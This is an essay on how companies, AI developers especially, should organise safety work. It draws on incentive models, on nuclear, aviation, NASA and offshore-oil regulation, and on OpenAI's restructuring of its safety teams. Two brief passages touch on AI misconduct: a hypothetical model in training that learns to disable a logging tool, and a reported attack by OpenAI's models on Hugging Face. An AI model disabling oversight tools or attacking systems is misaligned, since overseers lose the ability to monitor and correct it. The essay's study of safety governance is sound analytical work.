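Suppose too that how tired the engineer gets depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂. An extra hour is then equally tiring on either task, but it earns the engineer *b*₁ if spent on speed and *b*₂ if spent on safety. If *b*₁ is even slightly higher, the engineer does best to spend every hour on speed. The company gets both kinds of work only if the two rates are equal. The engineer then doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow instructions.

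The company can't simply set both rates high, because most people dislike having their income depend on luck and want compensation for it. In the model this compensation is

½*r*(*b*₁²σ₁² + *b*₂²σ₂²),

where *r* is the engineer's dislike of risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two errors, meaning how widely they scatter. When the safety measure is very noisy, a high *b*₂ is expensive, so the company lowers it. It must then lower *b*₁ as well, or the engineer will abandon safety. If the company cannot measure safety at all, both rates fall to zero and the best contract is a flat salary, however well it can measure speed. A salaried engineer still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point.

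This may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. The bonus would encourage builders to neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. As long as safety tests are unreliable, a launch bonus for AI engineers looks more like the homeowner's case.

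Now suppose the company has two engineers and can either give both of them both tasks or give each of them one. The product is worthless without a minimum of safety work, which a salaried engineer will do if asked. Beyond that, each extra hour on either task is worth 1 to the company. Let the variance of the error be 0.25 for speed and 4 for safety, and set both the dislike of risk and the rate at which work becomes tiring to 1. The best bonus rate is then

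*b* = 1 / (1 + total variance of the measures in that engineer's pay).

An engineer who does both tasks should get an incentive rate of 0.19 on each, while a speed specialist should get 0.8 and a safety specialist 0.2. After allowing for fatigue and risk, the two generalists together add 0.19 to the company's gains compared with flat salaries, and the two specialists together add 0.5.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the speed specialist. The safety specialist's bonus rate is hardly higher than a generalist's. So in this example, dividing the goals mainly lets the company push harder for speed without drawing anyone's attention away from safety, and does much less to increase safety work.

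Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general result for two identical workers and many small tasks. The employer should give each task to only one person, because if two shared it, both would bear the same risk from luck and the employer would have to compensate both for it. The employer should also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in the other, which should have weaker bonuses and less strenuous work. An employer can also protect poorly measured work by restricting activities that compete with it. For example, a developer might keep its safety testers off launch work.

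In their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can group tasks however it likes, but they admit that this is often unrealistic. A factory worker may always be able to go faster by being less careful, even if someone else is responsible for quality. Likewise, an AI engineer with a large launch bonus may work carelessly and leave a safety colleague to find the problems. The case for separating the two goals is therefore strongest when safety is much harder to measure than speed and the people working on speed can do little to undermine safety.

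### Paying people to argue opposite sides

A safety unit on flat salaries has no financial reason to look hard for faults. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied how to motivate such a search when the decision-maker cannot observe effort and can reward people only according to the final decision. They compared one neutral investigator with two people who argue for opposite causes, like prosecutors and defence lawyers.

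The release-date example illustrates the argument. The manager plans to release a model in four weeks. Good evidence of urgent demand would justify releasing now, and good evidence of danger would justify waiting twelve weeks. If there is evidence of both or neither, the plan stands. Looking for either kind of evidence costs an investigator 1 and succeeds 30% of the time.

A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the plan changes has a 30% chance of earning it after one search. After two searches the chance is 42%, because the plan changes only if exactly one search succeeds (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 8.3 to cover that search's cost of 1. On average the manager pays 3.5 for two searches that cost 2 in total. The neutral investigator is expensive because a second success would cancel the bonus earned by the first.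 If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough to motivate both.

Using two advocates avoids this problem. One earns a bonus if the release moves forward and the other if it moves back. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time, so a bonus of 4.8 is enough. The manager pays 2 in total on average, a little over half the price of getting the same evidence from one person. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows the decision-maker to pay for information as well as outcomes, and still finds that biased agents cost less than impartial ones.

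No sensible company would pay safety staff a bonus for every delay, since they would be tempted to exaggerate. But reputation can provide some of the same incentive. Someone whose job is to find faults gains standing by finding them, provided that colleagues can check the evidence. The manager's response also matters, because a unit that expects nobody to act on its reports will eventually stop looking very hard. If the manager ignored half of the safety advocate's successful findings, the advocate's chance of winning would halve and the necessary bonus would double.

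If evidence can be hidden, a neutral investigator who finds evidence for both sides, which happens 9% of the time, can hide one side's evidence and collect the bonus. The manager then abandons a plan that the full evidence supports. Separate advocates prevent this because each presents the evidence for their own side.

However, advocates may also discover things that hurt their own cause. A product team running a trial with customers might notice that the model leaks private data, and it has a reason to keep quiet. Its silence does no harm if the safety unit finds the same leak, but if only the product team can see the trial's records, the manager may never learn of it.

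Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who can hide their findings from a decision-maker who has not committed to paying them by outcome. Under their assumptions, each expert searches less when the others search more. Adding a second expert can therefore reduce the first one's effort, and the decision-maker may be better off consulting only one biased expert, even when another with the opposite bias is available. If a developer adds a safety unit, its product team may stop testing for faults, and the total evidence could fall. Dewatripont and Tirole's result seems most useful where the company can limit concealment, perhaps by giving the safety unit direct access to test records.

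The two sides also need comparable resources. In Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey's *Information Gatekeepers*, two adversaries pay to gather public evidence that might sway a decision-maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted, though they made mistakes about 15% of the time. Evidence about a dangerous capability can require processors, outside experts and weeks of work, whereas sales staff may need only a few calls to customers. If the safety unit also has a small budget, the manager will hear a well-researched case for launching and a thin one against it.

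### Different units need help to agree

An executive can judge between two advocates when a release is due, but units that depend on each other every week need a more permanent way of settling disagreements. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, examined this problem in ten American companies, six in plastics, two in packaged food and two in containers.

Lawrence and Lorsch asked how much the sales, production and research departments differed in their goals, how far ahead their members thought, how formal they were and how their members dealt with one another. Plastics researchers might think years ahead while sales staff worried about this month's orders. Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences *differentiation*. They then asked how well integrated the departments were.

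The more departments differed, the harder they usually found it to cooperate. But the most economically successful companies managed to have both strong specialists and smooth cooperation, as the management podcast Talking About Organizations explains in its discussion of the research.

How much departments needed to differ, and how much coordination they needed, depended on the company's business. Plastics companies faced fast-changing science and uncertain markets, and the successful ones combined very different departments with special staff or teams to coordinate them. The container business was steadier, so its departments needed to differ less and the ordinary chain of command could handle most of the coordination.

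The people who did this work well in plastics generally understood both sides, and their influence came more from knowledge than from rank. Successful companies also tended to bring disputes into the open instead of smoothing them over or letting the stronger department win. An AI developer probably has more in common with the plastics companies. Its safety testers may be experts in biology or computer security who worry about rare disasters, while its product managers watch customers and rivals. Someone who understands both the test results and the product is more likely to resolve their disputes well than a chief executive who settles them by rank alone.

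Ten companies are too few to settle the matter, and prosperous companies may have more time and money for coordination. Later research reaches a similar conclusion, though. *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* looks at companies that try to develop new products while making the most of existing ones. It treats separate units as a way to keep up conflicting activities, but argues that companies must still coordinate those activities and combine the results, for example through close relations among senior managers.

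Integration also gets harder as a company adds units, because each pair of units has a relationship to manage. A developer with separate teams for biological risks, cybersecurity, privacy, fairness, products and computing has fifteen such relationships, while one with a single safety unit and a single product team has one.

### When everyone pursues every goal

Another reason to divide goals is that people who must satisfy all of them at once may end up changing nothing. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, explored this possibility with a computer simulation. They objected to Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that each activity serves one goal. When a teacher encourages discussion, for example, students may understand the problem better but lose track of the lesson. An employer can't sort work into measurable and unmeasurable jobs if a single action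 affects both measurable and unmeasurable goals.

Their simulated company makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, each of which affects every goal by a random amount. At each step the company considers reversing one decision, and it does so only if the change helps at least one goal and harms none, so managers cannot make trade-offs. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the 250-step simulation 250 times and measured average performance across the goals on a scale from 0 to 1.

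The company starts at about 0.5. In the simplest version, where decisions don't affect one another, it reaches 0.66 with one goal but only 0.58 with two. With eight goals it makes essentially no progress.

When goals are unrelated, reversing a decision has an even chance of helping any one of them. The chance of helping two goals at once is one in four, but the chance of helping eight is only one in 256. A company with 24 decisions can expect to find about six acceptable changes if it has two goals, but has less than a 10% chance of finding even one if it has eight.

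Ethiraj and Levinthal then made the decisions depend on one another, grouped them into four departments and tried three remedies. In the first, the whole company pursued one goal throughout and ignored the rest. In the second, each department had its own goal or pair of goals. In the third, the company pursued one goal at a time and switched periodically, a practice Cyert and March had described. All three worked better than pursuing all the goals at once. With four goals, they performed about equally well. With eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best because every goal had a department working on it.

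This is encouraging for a developer with many objectives, but less so for one whose main conflict is between safety and speed, because having two goals slowed the simulated company without paralysing it. Dividing the goals also helped less when departments' decisions were closely linked, since each department kept undoing the others' work. When the goals opposed each other as well, Ethiraj and Levinthal found that switching between them looked better than dividing them. Both conditions often hold for safety and speed in a single AI model, so the simulation gives only weak support for a separate safety unit.

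However, it would be rash to conclude that developers should alternate between goals. When the simulated company switched goals, its average performance fell sharply, mainly because it did worse on the goal it had just left. Later gains can make up for this in the simulation, but a developer that becomes less safe while it concentrates on products might cause an accident that no later improvement can reverse. The paralysis also depends on managers being unable to weigh one goal against another. The manager who scored each release date as value minus twice the risk would avoid it, although real managers may be less consistent.

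Evidence from real companies is also mixed. Sengul's *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* describes his research with a colleague on French manufacturers. Firms tended to improve on a measure when they made it an explicit goal, but improvement became less likely with each goal they added. This supports the idea that too many goals interfere with one another.

However, a firm's results on two goals, such as efficiency and quality, moved together more closely when it pursued them together than when it pursued them separately. Sengul suggests that pursuing both can help a firm find changes that improve both. For instance, an AI engineer who cares about both safety and speed might think of a faster test, whereas two separate teams might only argue about how long the existing test should take.

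Sengul also found that firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay coped better with several goals, while those that relied on information technology to coordinate coped worse. The finding on pay seems to contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about bonuses, but bonuses may be safer in manufacturing because a manufacturer can count defective parts much more easily than a developer can count disasters it has avoided.

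### When a separate safety unit learns too late

Engineers make many of the choices that determine a model's safety long before anyone tests the finished product. They decide which documents to train it on, which behaviour to reward and which tools to connect. Moonshot, for example, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. A safety unit that discovered the model's hacking skills only after training could ask for filters, but changing the data would require another training run.

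Suppose engineers make 300 design choices and three of them introduce a serious fault. An engineer who notices a fault immediately can fix it in a day, but fixing it after training takes 20 days. If the engineers catch two of the faults immediately and the safety unit catches the third after training, the repairs take 22 days. If the engineers leave all three to the safety unit, the repairs take 60 days, even if the unit misses nothing.

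Once a safety unit exists, the engineers may well look less hard for faults themselves, because that is now officially someone else's job. They also know things a tester can't easily find out, such as which shortcuts they took in a hurry or which odd results they ignored. A tester who sees only the finished model has to rediscover these weaknesses.

Finding a fault late also makes it harder to act on. By the time the safety unit objects, the company has paid for training and perhaps announced a release date, so the cost of delay, *C*, is high. If a fix that would have taken one day in the first month takes twenty in the last, the company may decide it isn't worth making.

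Some checks are better done by people other than the engineers who built the system. People who designed a system tend to test for the problems they already had in mind, and few software engineers know enough virology to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. Sengul concludes from his research on companies with both commercial and social aims that they should keep the aims together when one activity serves both, and use specialised units when the aims require separate activities with different skills.

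Only some AI safety work can be separated from the work of making models more capable. Choosing training data affects both capability and safety, so the engineers who choose it should answer for both, preferably without a large launch bonus. Testing whether the finished model can help to make a weapon is a separate job for specialists. A developer can therefore give some safety work to a separate unit and leave the rest with its engineers. Weakening the engineers' bonuses will probably slow development somewhat, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect when the work is hard to separate.

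### Conditions for and against dividing the goals

An independent search for faults is also easiest to justify when the possible harm is large and permanent. None of these theories deals directly with disasters. Lawrence and Lorsch were interested in commercial success, for example, and Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged performance across goals. Calculating the value of testing can fill part of the gap. If a separate unit costs $2 million for each release and has a 1% chance of finding a fault that everyone else missed, it pays for itself when the fault would do more than $200 million of damage. If the company could undo 90% of the damage by withdrawing the product, that threshold rises to $2 billion.

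Some conditions will often favour a separate unit while others count against it. A flagship AI model may need specialist testers because it could do severe harm, but its safety may also depend on its engineers' daily choices. In such cases, a separate unit may be well worth having if it sees the work early and can change decisions. If it sees only the finished model and has no influence, it could be worse than having no unit, because the engineers may stop looking for faults while nobody acts on the ones the unit finds.

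| Condition | Separate units are better when | One unit is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Speed is easy to measure, safety is hard to measure, and different people can do the two kinds of work | The company can measure both goals well, or the same work determines both |
| Interdependence | Each unit can do most of its work without undoing the other's | Engineers' daily design choices largely determine safety |
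| Severity and reversibility of harm | A missed fault could do great damage that the company cannot undo | Faults do little damage and the company can correct them quickly |
| Need for specialists | Tests require knowledge that product engineers lack | Product engineers can learn to do the checks themselves |
| Strength of integration | People who understand both units can settle disputes, and safety findings change decisions | The units rarely talk, or one can ignore the other |

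## What happened when other industries separated safety from output

Governments have tried to separate safety from output several times, usually after a disaster. Their experience gives some support for dividing the two goals, but it also shows that a separation can be much weaker in practice than on paper, and that the next government may reverse it.

### Nuclear power: one agency becomes two

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, calls this balance a difficult goal in its *History*. By the early 1970s, critics were arguing that the AEC's rules were too weak to prevent a reactor meltdown or to limit the harm from one.

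Congress responded by breaking up the AEC. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January. The NRC regulated the industry, while the Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This is not very surprising, since the NRC had inherited many of the AEC's staff and habits. A company that moves its product engineers into a new safety unit might have the same experience.

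The NRC (2014) is more positive about the split, crediting it with making oversight of the industry credible. The NRC is not a neutral judge, but the separation has at least lasted. Both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. But the pressure to promote nuclear power continues. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

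### Aviation: a change of wording

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. According to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, the transportation secretary asked Congress to re-examine the two duties, and in October Congress removed the language about promotion.

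Congress did not entirely remove the FAA's duty to help the aviation industry grow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), the report in which negotiators from the two chambers explained their compromise, shows that the House wanted to delete the promotional language from several clauses. For one of them, the negotiators chose the Senate's version, which told the FAA to encourage air safety *in addition to* the development of civil aviation.

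The negotiators also wrote that they wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict, and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. Legislators rarely describe decoupling so frankly. Flying on American airlines became much safer over the next two decades, but the 1996 law is poor evidence for separating safety from output, because the FAA never separated them.

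### Boeing: approvals by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and can examine it while colleagues are still designing it. But the manufacturer pays them, and Boeing also selected and managed the ones who worked there.

In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

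In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to treat the software as a minor change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

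When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing's arrangement let safety staff see a design in time. But the employees who approved the design depended on the same hurried managers as its designers, so the FAA did not learn what those employees knew. An AI developer that places safety staff in its product teams faces a similar risk if product managers decide the safety staff's pay and promotion.

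Congress kept the system that lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf. In December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each of these employees itself and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again. Regulators seem to find it hard to do without the manufacturer's engineers, even after the MAX crashes.

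### NASA: safety offices without money or authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. After the *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change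 it.

By 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was deciding how much safety work to "buy" from the agency's space centres. The programme's manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety with only one person on the safety staff. An official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess work they had directed. The programme was also under pressure to keep to the International Space Station's construction schedule.

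While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the possible damage from a foam strike. The programme's managers refused, having decided long before anyone had analysed the strike that it was a maintenance problem.

The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Navy programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, while a separate technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The board wanted a similar authority for the shuttle. One of its members, Stephen Turcotte, told the journalist Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

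A technical authority differs from an ordinary safety office. NASA's safety staff had to win arguments in meetings where the other side nearly always had more information and more analysts. If they failed to persuade anyone, the launch went ahead. Under the Navy's arrangement, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement has to persuade the authority, and if the argument is inconclusive, the requirement stands. The authority's engineers also set the requirements from the beginning, so they do not have to wait for a finished design.

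It is hard to say how many accidents such authorities prevent. The board noted that the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force and commercial operators may also differ in their rockets, budgets and willingness to wait, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

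The shuttle's later record is just as hard to interpret. NASA gave engineers outside the programme more authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. Up to and including *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions. At that rate, the chance of completing 22 missions safely was

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

NASA would therefore probably have had a clean record even if the reform had achieved nothing.

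### Offshore oil: a separation that lasted fifteen years

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the presidential commission on the spill, which said this gave MMS "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The commission also said MMS had too little money and expertise, and inadequate rules.

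About a month after the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide MMS's work among three agencies. A new office took over revenue collection in October 2010, and a year later separate bureaus took over leasing and safety.

All three agencies stayed inside the Interior Department, which made the separation easy to undo. In July 2026 the department merged the two offshore bureaus, despite objections from Democrats and environmentalists that it was reversing a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). It is too early to know whether the merger has made drilling less safe.

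The NRC has lasted longer partly because Congress established it by law as an independent commission. A safety unit in an AI company is more like the offshore bureaus, because the executives who create it can usually dissolve it, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

Separate agencies can also remain close to the industry when their officials take jobs there. In August 2026, Matt Giacona, the government's head of offshore leasing, was about to leave for the oilfield services company Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had cemented the well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon. Regulators in any bureau have a reason to stay on good terms with an industry they hope to work for, though one job move does not show that an official made bad decisions.

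It is also unclear how far MMS's structure contributed to the spill. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the commission's chief counsel looked for ethical lapses at MMS that might have helped cause the blowout and found none. A shortage of engineers who understood deep-water wells could have been as damaging as a conflict of interest, and splitting the agency into three does not fix that shortage.

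### Evidence from 144 agencies

Policymakers also blamed conflicting duties for the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation that became a book in 2017, tested whether regulators with other major duties generally perform worse. It covered 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every government programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of each score that measured how well a programme met its goals, from 0 to 100, and averaged it across each agency's programmes, weighted by funding.

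| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other major duties | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored nine points below the others, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about the same when Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leanings, or compared agencies within the same department. Agencies with most other combinations of duties did not score significantly lower, so having several kinds of work does not by itself explain the gap.

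However, the mixed agencies were no worse at regulating than at their other work. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so they seem to have been mediocre at both. This fits poorly with the usual account of these disasters, in which an agency neglects safety because it cares more about output.

A later article by Carrigan, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting attitudes towards the same people or companies. For example, an official who has spent months persuading an oil company to bid for a lease may find it hard to threaten that company with a fine, and the company may become wary of both conversations.

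The scores have serious limits as evidence about safety. An agency can meet all its goals in the years before a disaster, and one that neglects regulation may also set itself easy regulatory goals. A review from the Cato Institute points out that a regulator could score well while efficiently destroying an industry. The scores may also have been politically biased, since the Bush administration ran the exercise and more conservative agencies scored higher. A difference in leanings as large as that between the departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with a difference of about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing duties. Finally, the agencies Carrigan studied were not given mixed duties at random, and governments may give such duties to agencies whose work is already difficult.

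Even so, the results are a reasonable argument for separation. But Carrigan argues that combining duties is sometimes better, because work towards conflicting goals can still need close coordination. After the financial crisis, critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it could concentrate on monetary policy. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that the Fed's expertise suited it to the job. Other defenders said that supervising banks also gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in emergencies. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice chair to oversee it. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which probably did less harm than moving supervision would have, because protecting borrowers has less to do with setting interest rates.

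Separation may also address the wrong problem. MMS had already kept its revenue and offshore staff largely apart, with most revenue staff in Colorado and many offshore staff in Louisiana. Carrigan gives more weight to politics, since elected officials and the public wanted more offshore oil and MMS's priorities reflected that. If this is right, an independent safety bureau that answered to the same politicians would have faced much the same pressure. Similarly, if an AI developer rushes releases because its board is determined to beat a rival, a new safety unit will not remove the cause.

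### How far the lessons apply to AI

The AEC, the FAA and MMS regulated other organisations' products, whereas an AI developer's safety unit checks its own company's products. The regulators could separate their duties without redesigning a reactor or a drilling rig, but a developer that separates safety from product work may be dividing up the design of the model. NASA and Boeing are closer comparisons, and in both cases the most obvious weakness was that the people checking safety depended on the people they were checking. That supports giving an AI safety unit its own budget and protecting its staff's careers, even if they work beside product engineers every day.

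These cases are also a biased sample. All the reforms except the AEC's followed disasters, and investigators who look for organisational faults after a disaster usually find some. Agencies that have combined safety and output for decades without an accident are rarely investigated in this way. Disasters are also rare enough that a decade without one is likely after almost any reform, as the shuttle's record suggests.

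AI developers also have no agreed way to measure safety. Airlines can count crashes per million flights and the Navy can count reactor-years. There are comparable figures for self-driving cars, such as accidents per mile, but not for a language model that millions of people use for different purposes. A developer that separates its safety unit from its product teams may therefore never learn whether the change helped.

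The lack of measures also makes a technical authority harder to copy. The Navy's authority enforces detailed engineering requirements, whereas developers' safety frameworks leave much more to judgement. A developer would have to write safety requirements precise enough for people to agree on what counts as an exception before it could give anyone control over exceptions.

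## Where AI developers place their safety teams

Boeing's safety staff worked alongside its aircraft designers, while NASA's worked in separate offices. Both groups depended on the managers whose work they were checking. AI developers have tried both arrangements and two others, and some have switched more than once.

A developer can set up a separate safety unit with its own head, or place safety staff inside its research and product teams. It can also run a central office that writes the rules and has a representative in each team, or put safety staff under the policy or legal department.

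| Arrangement | Access to information | Independence | Closeness to the work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety unit | Depends on what other teams share | High, if it has its own budget | Low | It finds problems late, or nobody acts on them |
| Safety staff in research or product teams | Very good | Low, because managers with launch dates decide pay and promotion | High | Staff give way to the deadline |
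| Central office with representatives | Good, but often second-hand | Fairly high in the office, low for the representatives | Moderate | Teams don't know how to apply the office's rules |
| Policy or legal affairs | Mostly formal reports | Independent of the launch, but not of the company's public image | Low | Staff write documents for regulators while engineers design the model without them |

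Suppose a model in training learns to switch off a logging tool because the tool slows it down. A safety researcher on the training team may notice this the same afternoon and persuade an engineer to change what the training rewards. But if their shared manager has promised a finished model by Friday, the researcher may not raise the problem. A separate safety unit has less reason to keep quiet, but it might not discover the behaviour until five weeks later, when fixing it requires more training.

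A central safety office depends heavily on its representative in each team, who may be an engineer with one day a week for safety. The representative has to notice a model's problematic behaviour, realise that the office should be told, and then report a colleague's problem to people outside the team. Safety staff based in policy or legal affairs would probably learn of the behaviour from a test report, if at all. They may be the best people to say whether the company must tell a regulator, but they are badly placed to find out why the model behaved that way.

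### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff often enough to have tried most of these arrangements. Dave Willner, the head of its trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. OpenAI stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment would study how to control AI more capable than people, and Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models.

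OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety culture, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI said it would integrate the team's members into its other research groups.

That September, OpenAI set up a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. By February 2026 it had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes a broader role, as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend.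 If TechCrunch's description is right, disbanding the team was a serious loss.

Platformer's description seems more accurate, because OpenAI had a separate alignment team. During Elon Musk's legal battle with the company, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, listed that team along with groups for safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* gives the total number of safety staff in its title. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research previously done by groups OpenAI had dissolved.

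Preparedness lasted longer but kept losing its leaders. Aleksander Madry led it first, and later Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who by April 2025 had become an intern in one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head to work inside Safety Systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Preparedness had started out alongside Safety Systems but was now part of it. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026.

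OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when it combined its safety and research teams. *Wired*'s Maxwell Zeff obtained a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already head of alignment and a vice president of research, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

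Chen argued in the memo that safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The shorter intervals are a good reason for the merger, because they make late testing even less useful. OpenAI also put its safety teams under Glaese, who has a background in alignment, rather than under someone who had only tried to make models more capable.

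The drawback is that one executive now hears both sides of most disputes before anyone more senior does. If Jain thinks a training method is dangerous and a research manager disagrees, Glaese can settle the matter, and Chen may hear only the conclusion. OpenAI has put both goals under one executive again, and a manager in that position can gradually accept lower standards without deciding to.

OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Either OpenAI separated safety and research again after the first merger, or that merger was limited.

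The merger came as many of OpenAI's safety leaders were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Senior commercial staff left in the same weeks as OpenAI prepared to sell shares, so it can't be assumed that every departure was a protest about safety. The safety leaders took with them years of knowledge about which tests to trust and which managers to press.

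### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had each taken over part of the work, such as biology or cybersecurity. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

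OpenAI denied the report the next day, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* reported that Scandinaro would now concentrate on the implications of self-improving AI.

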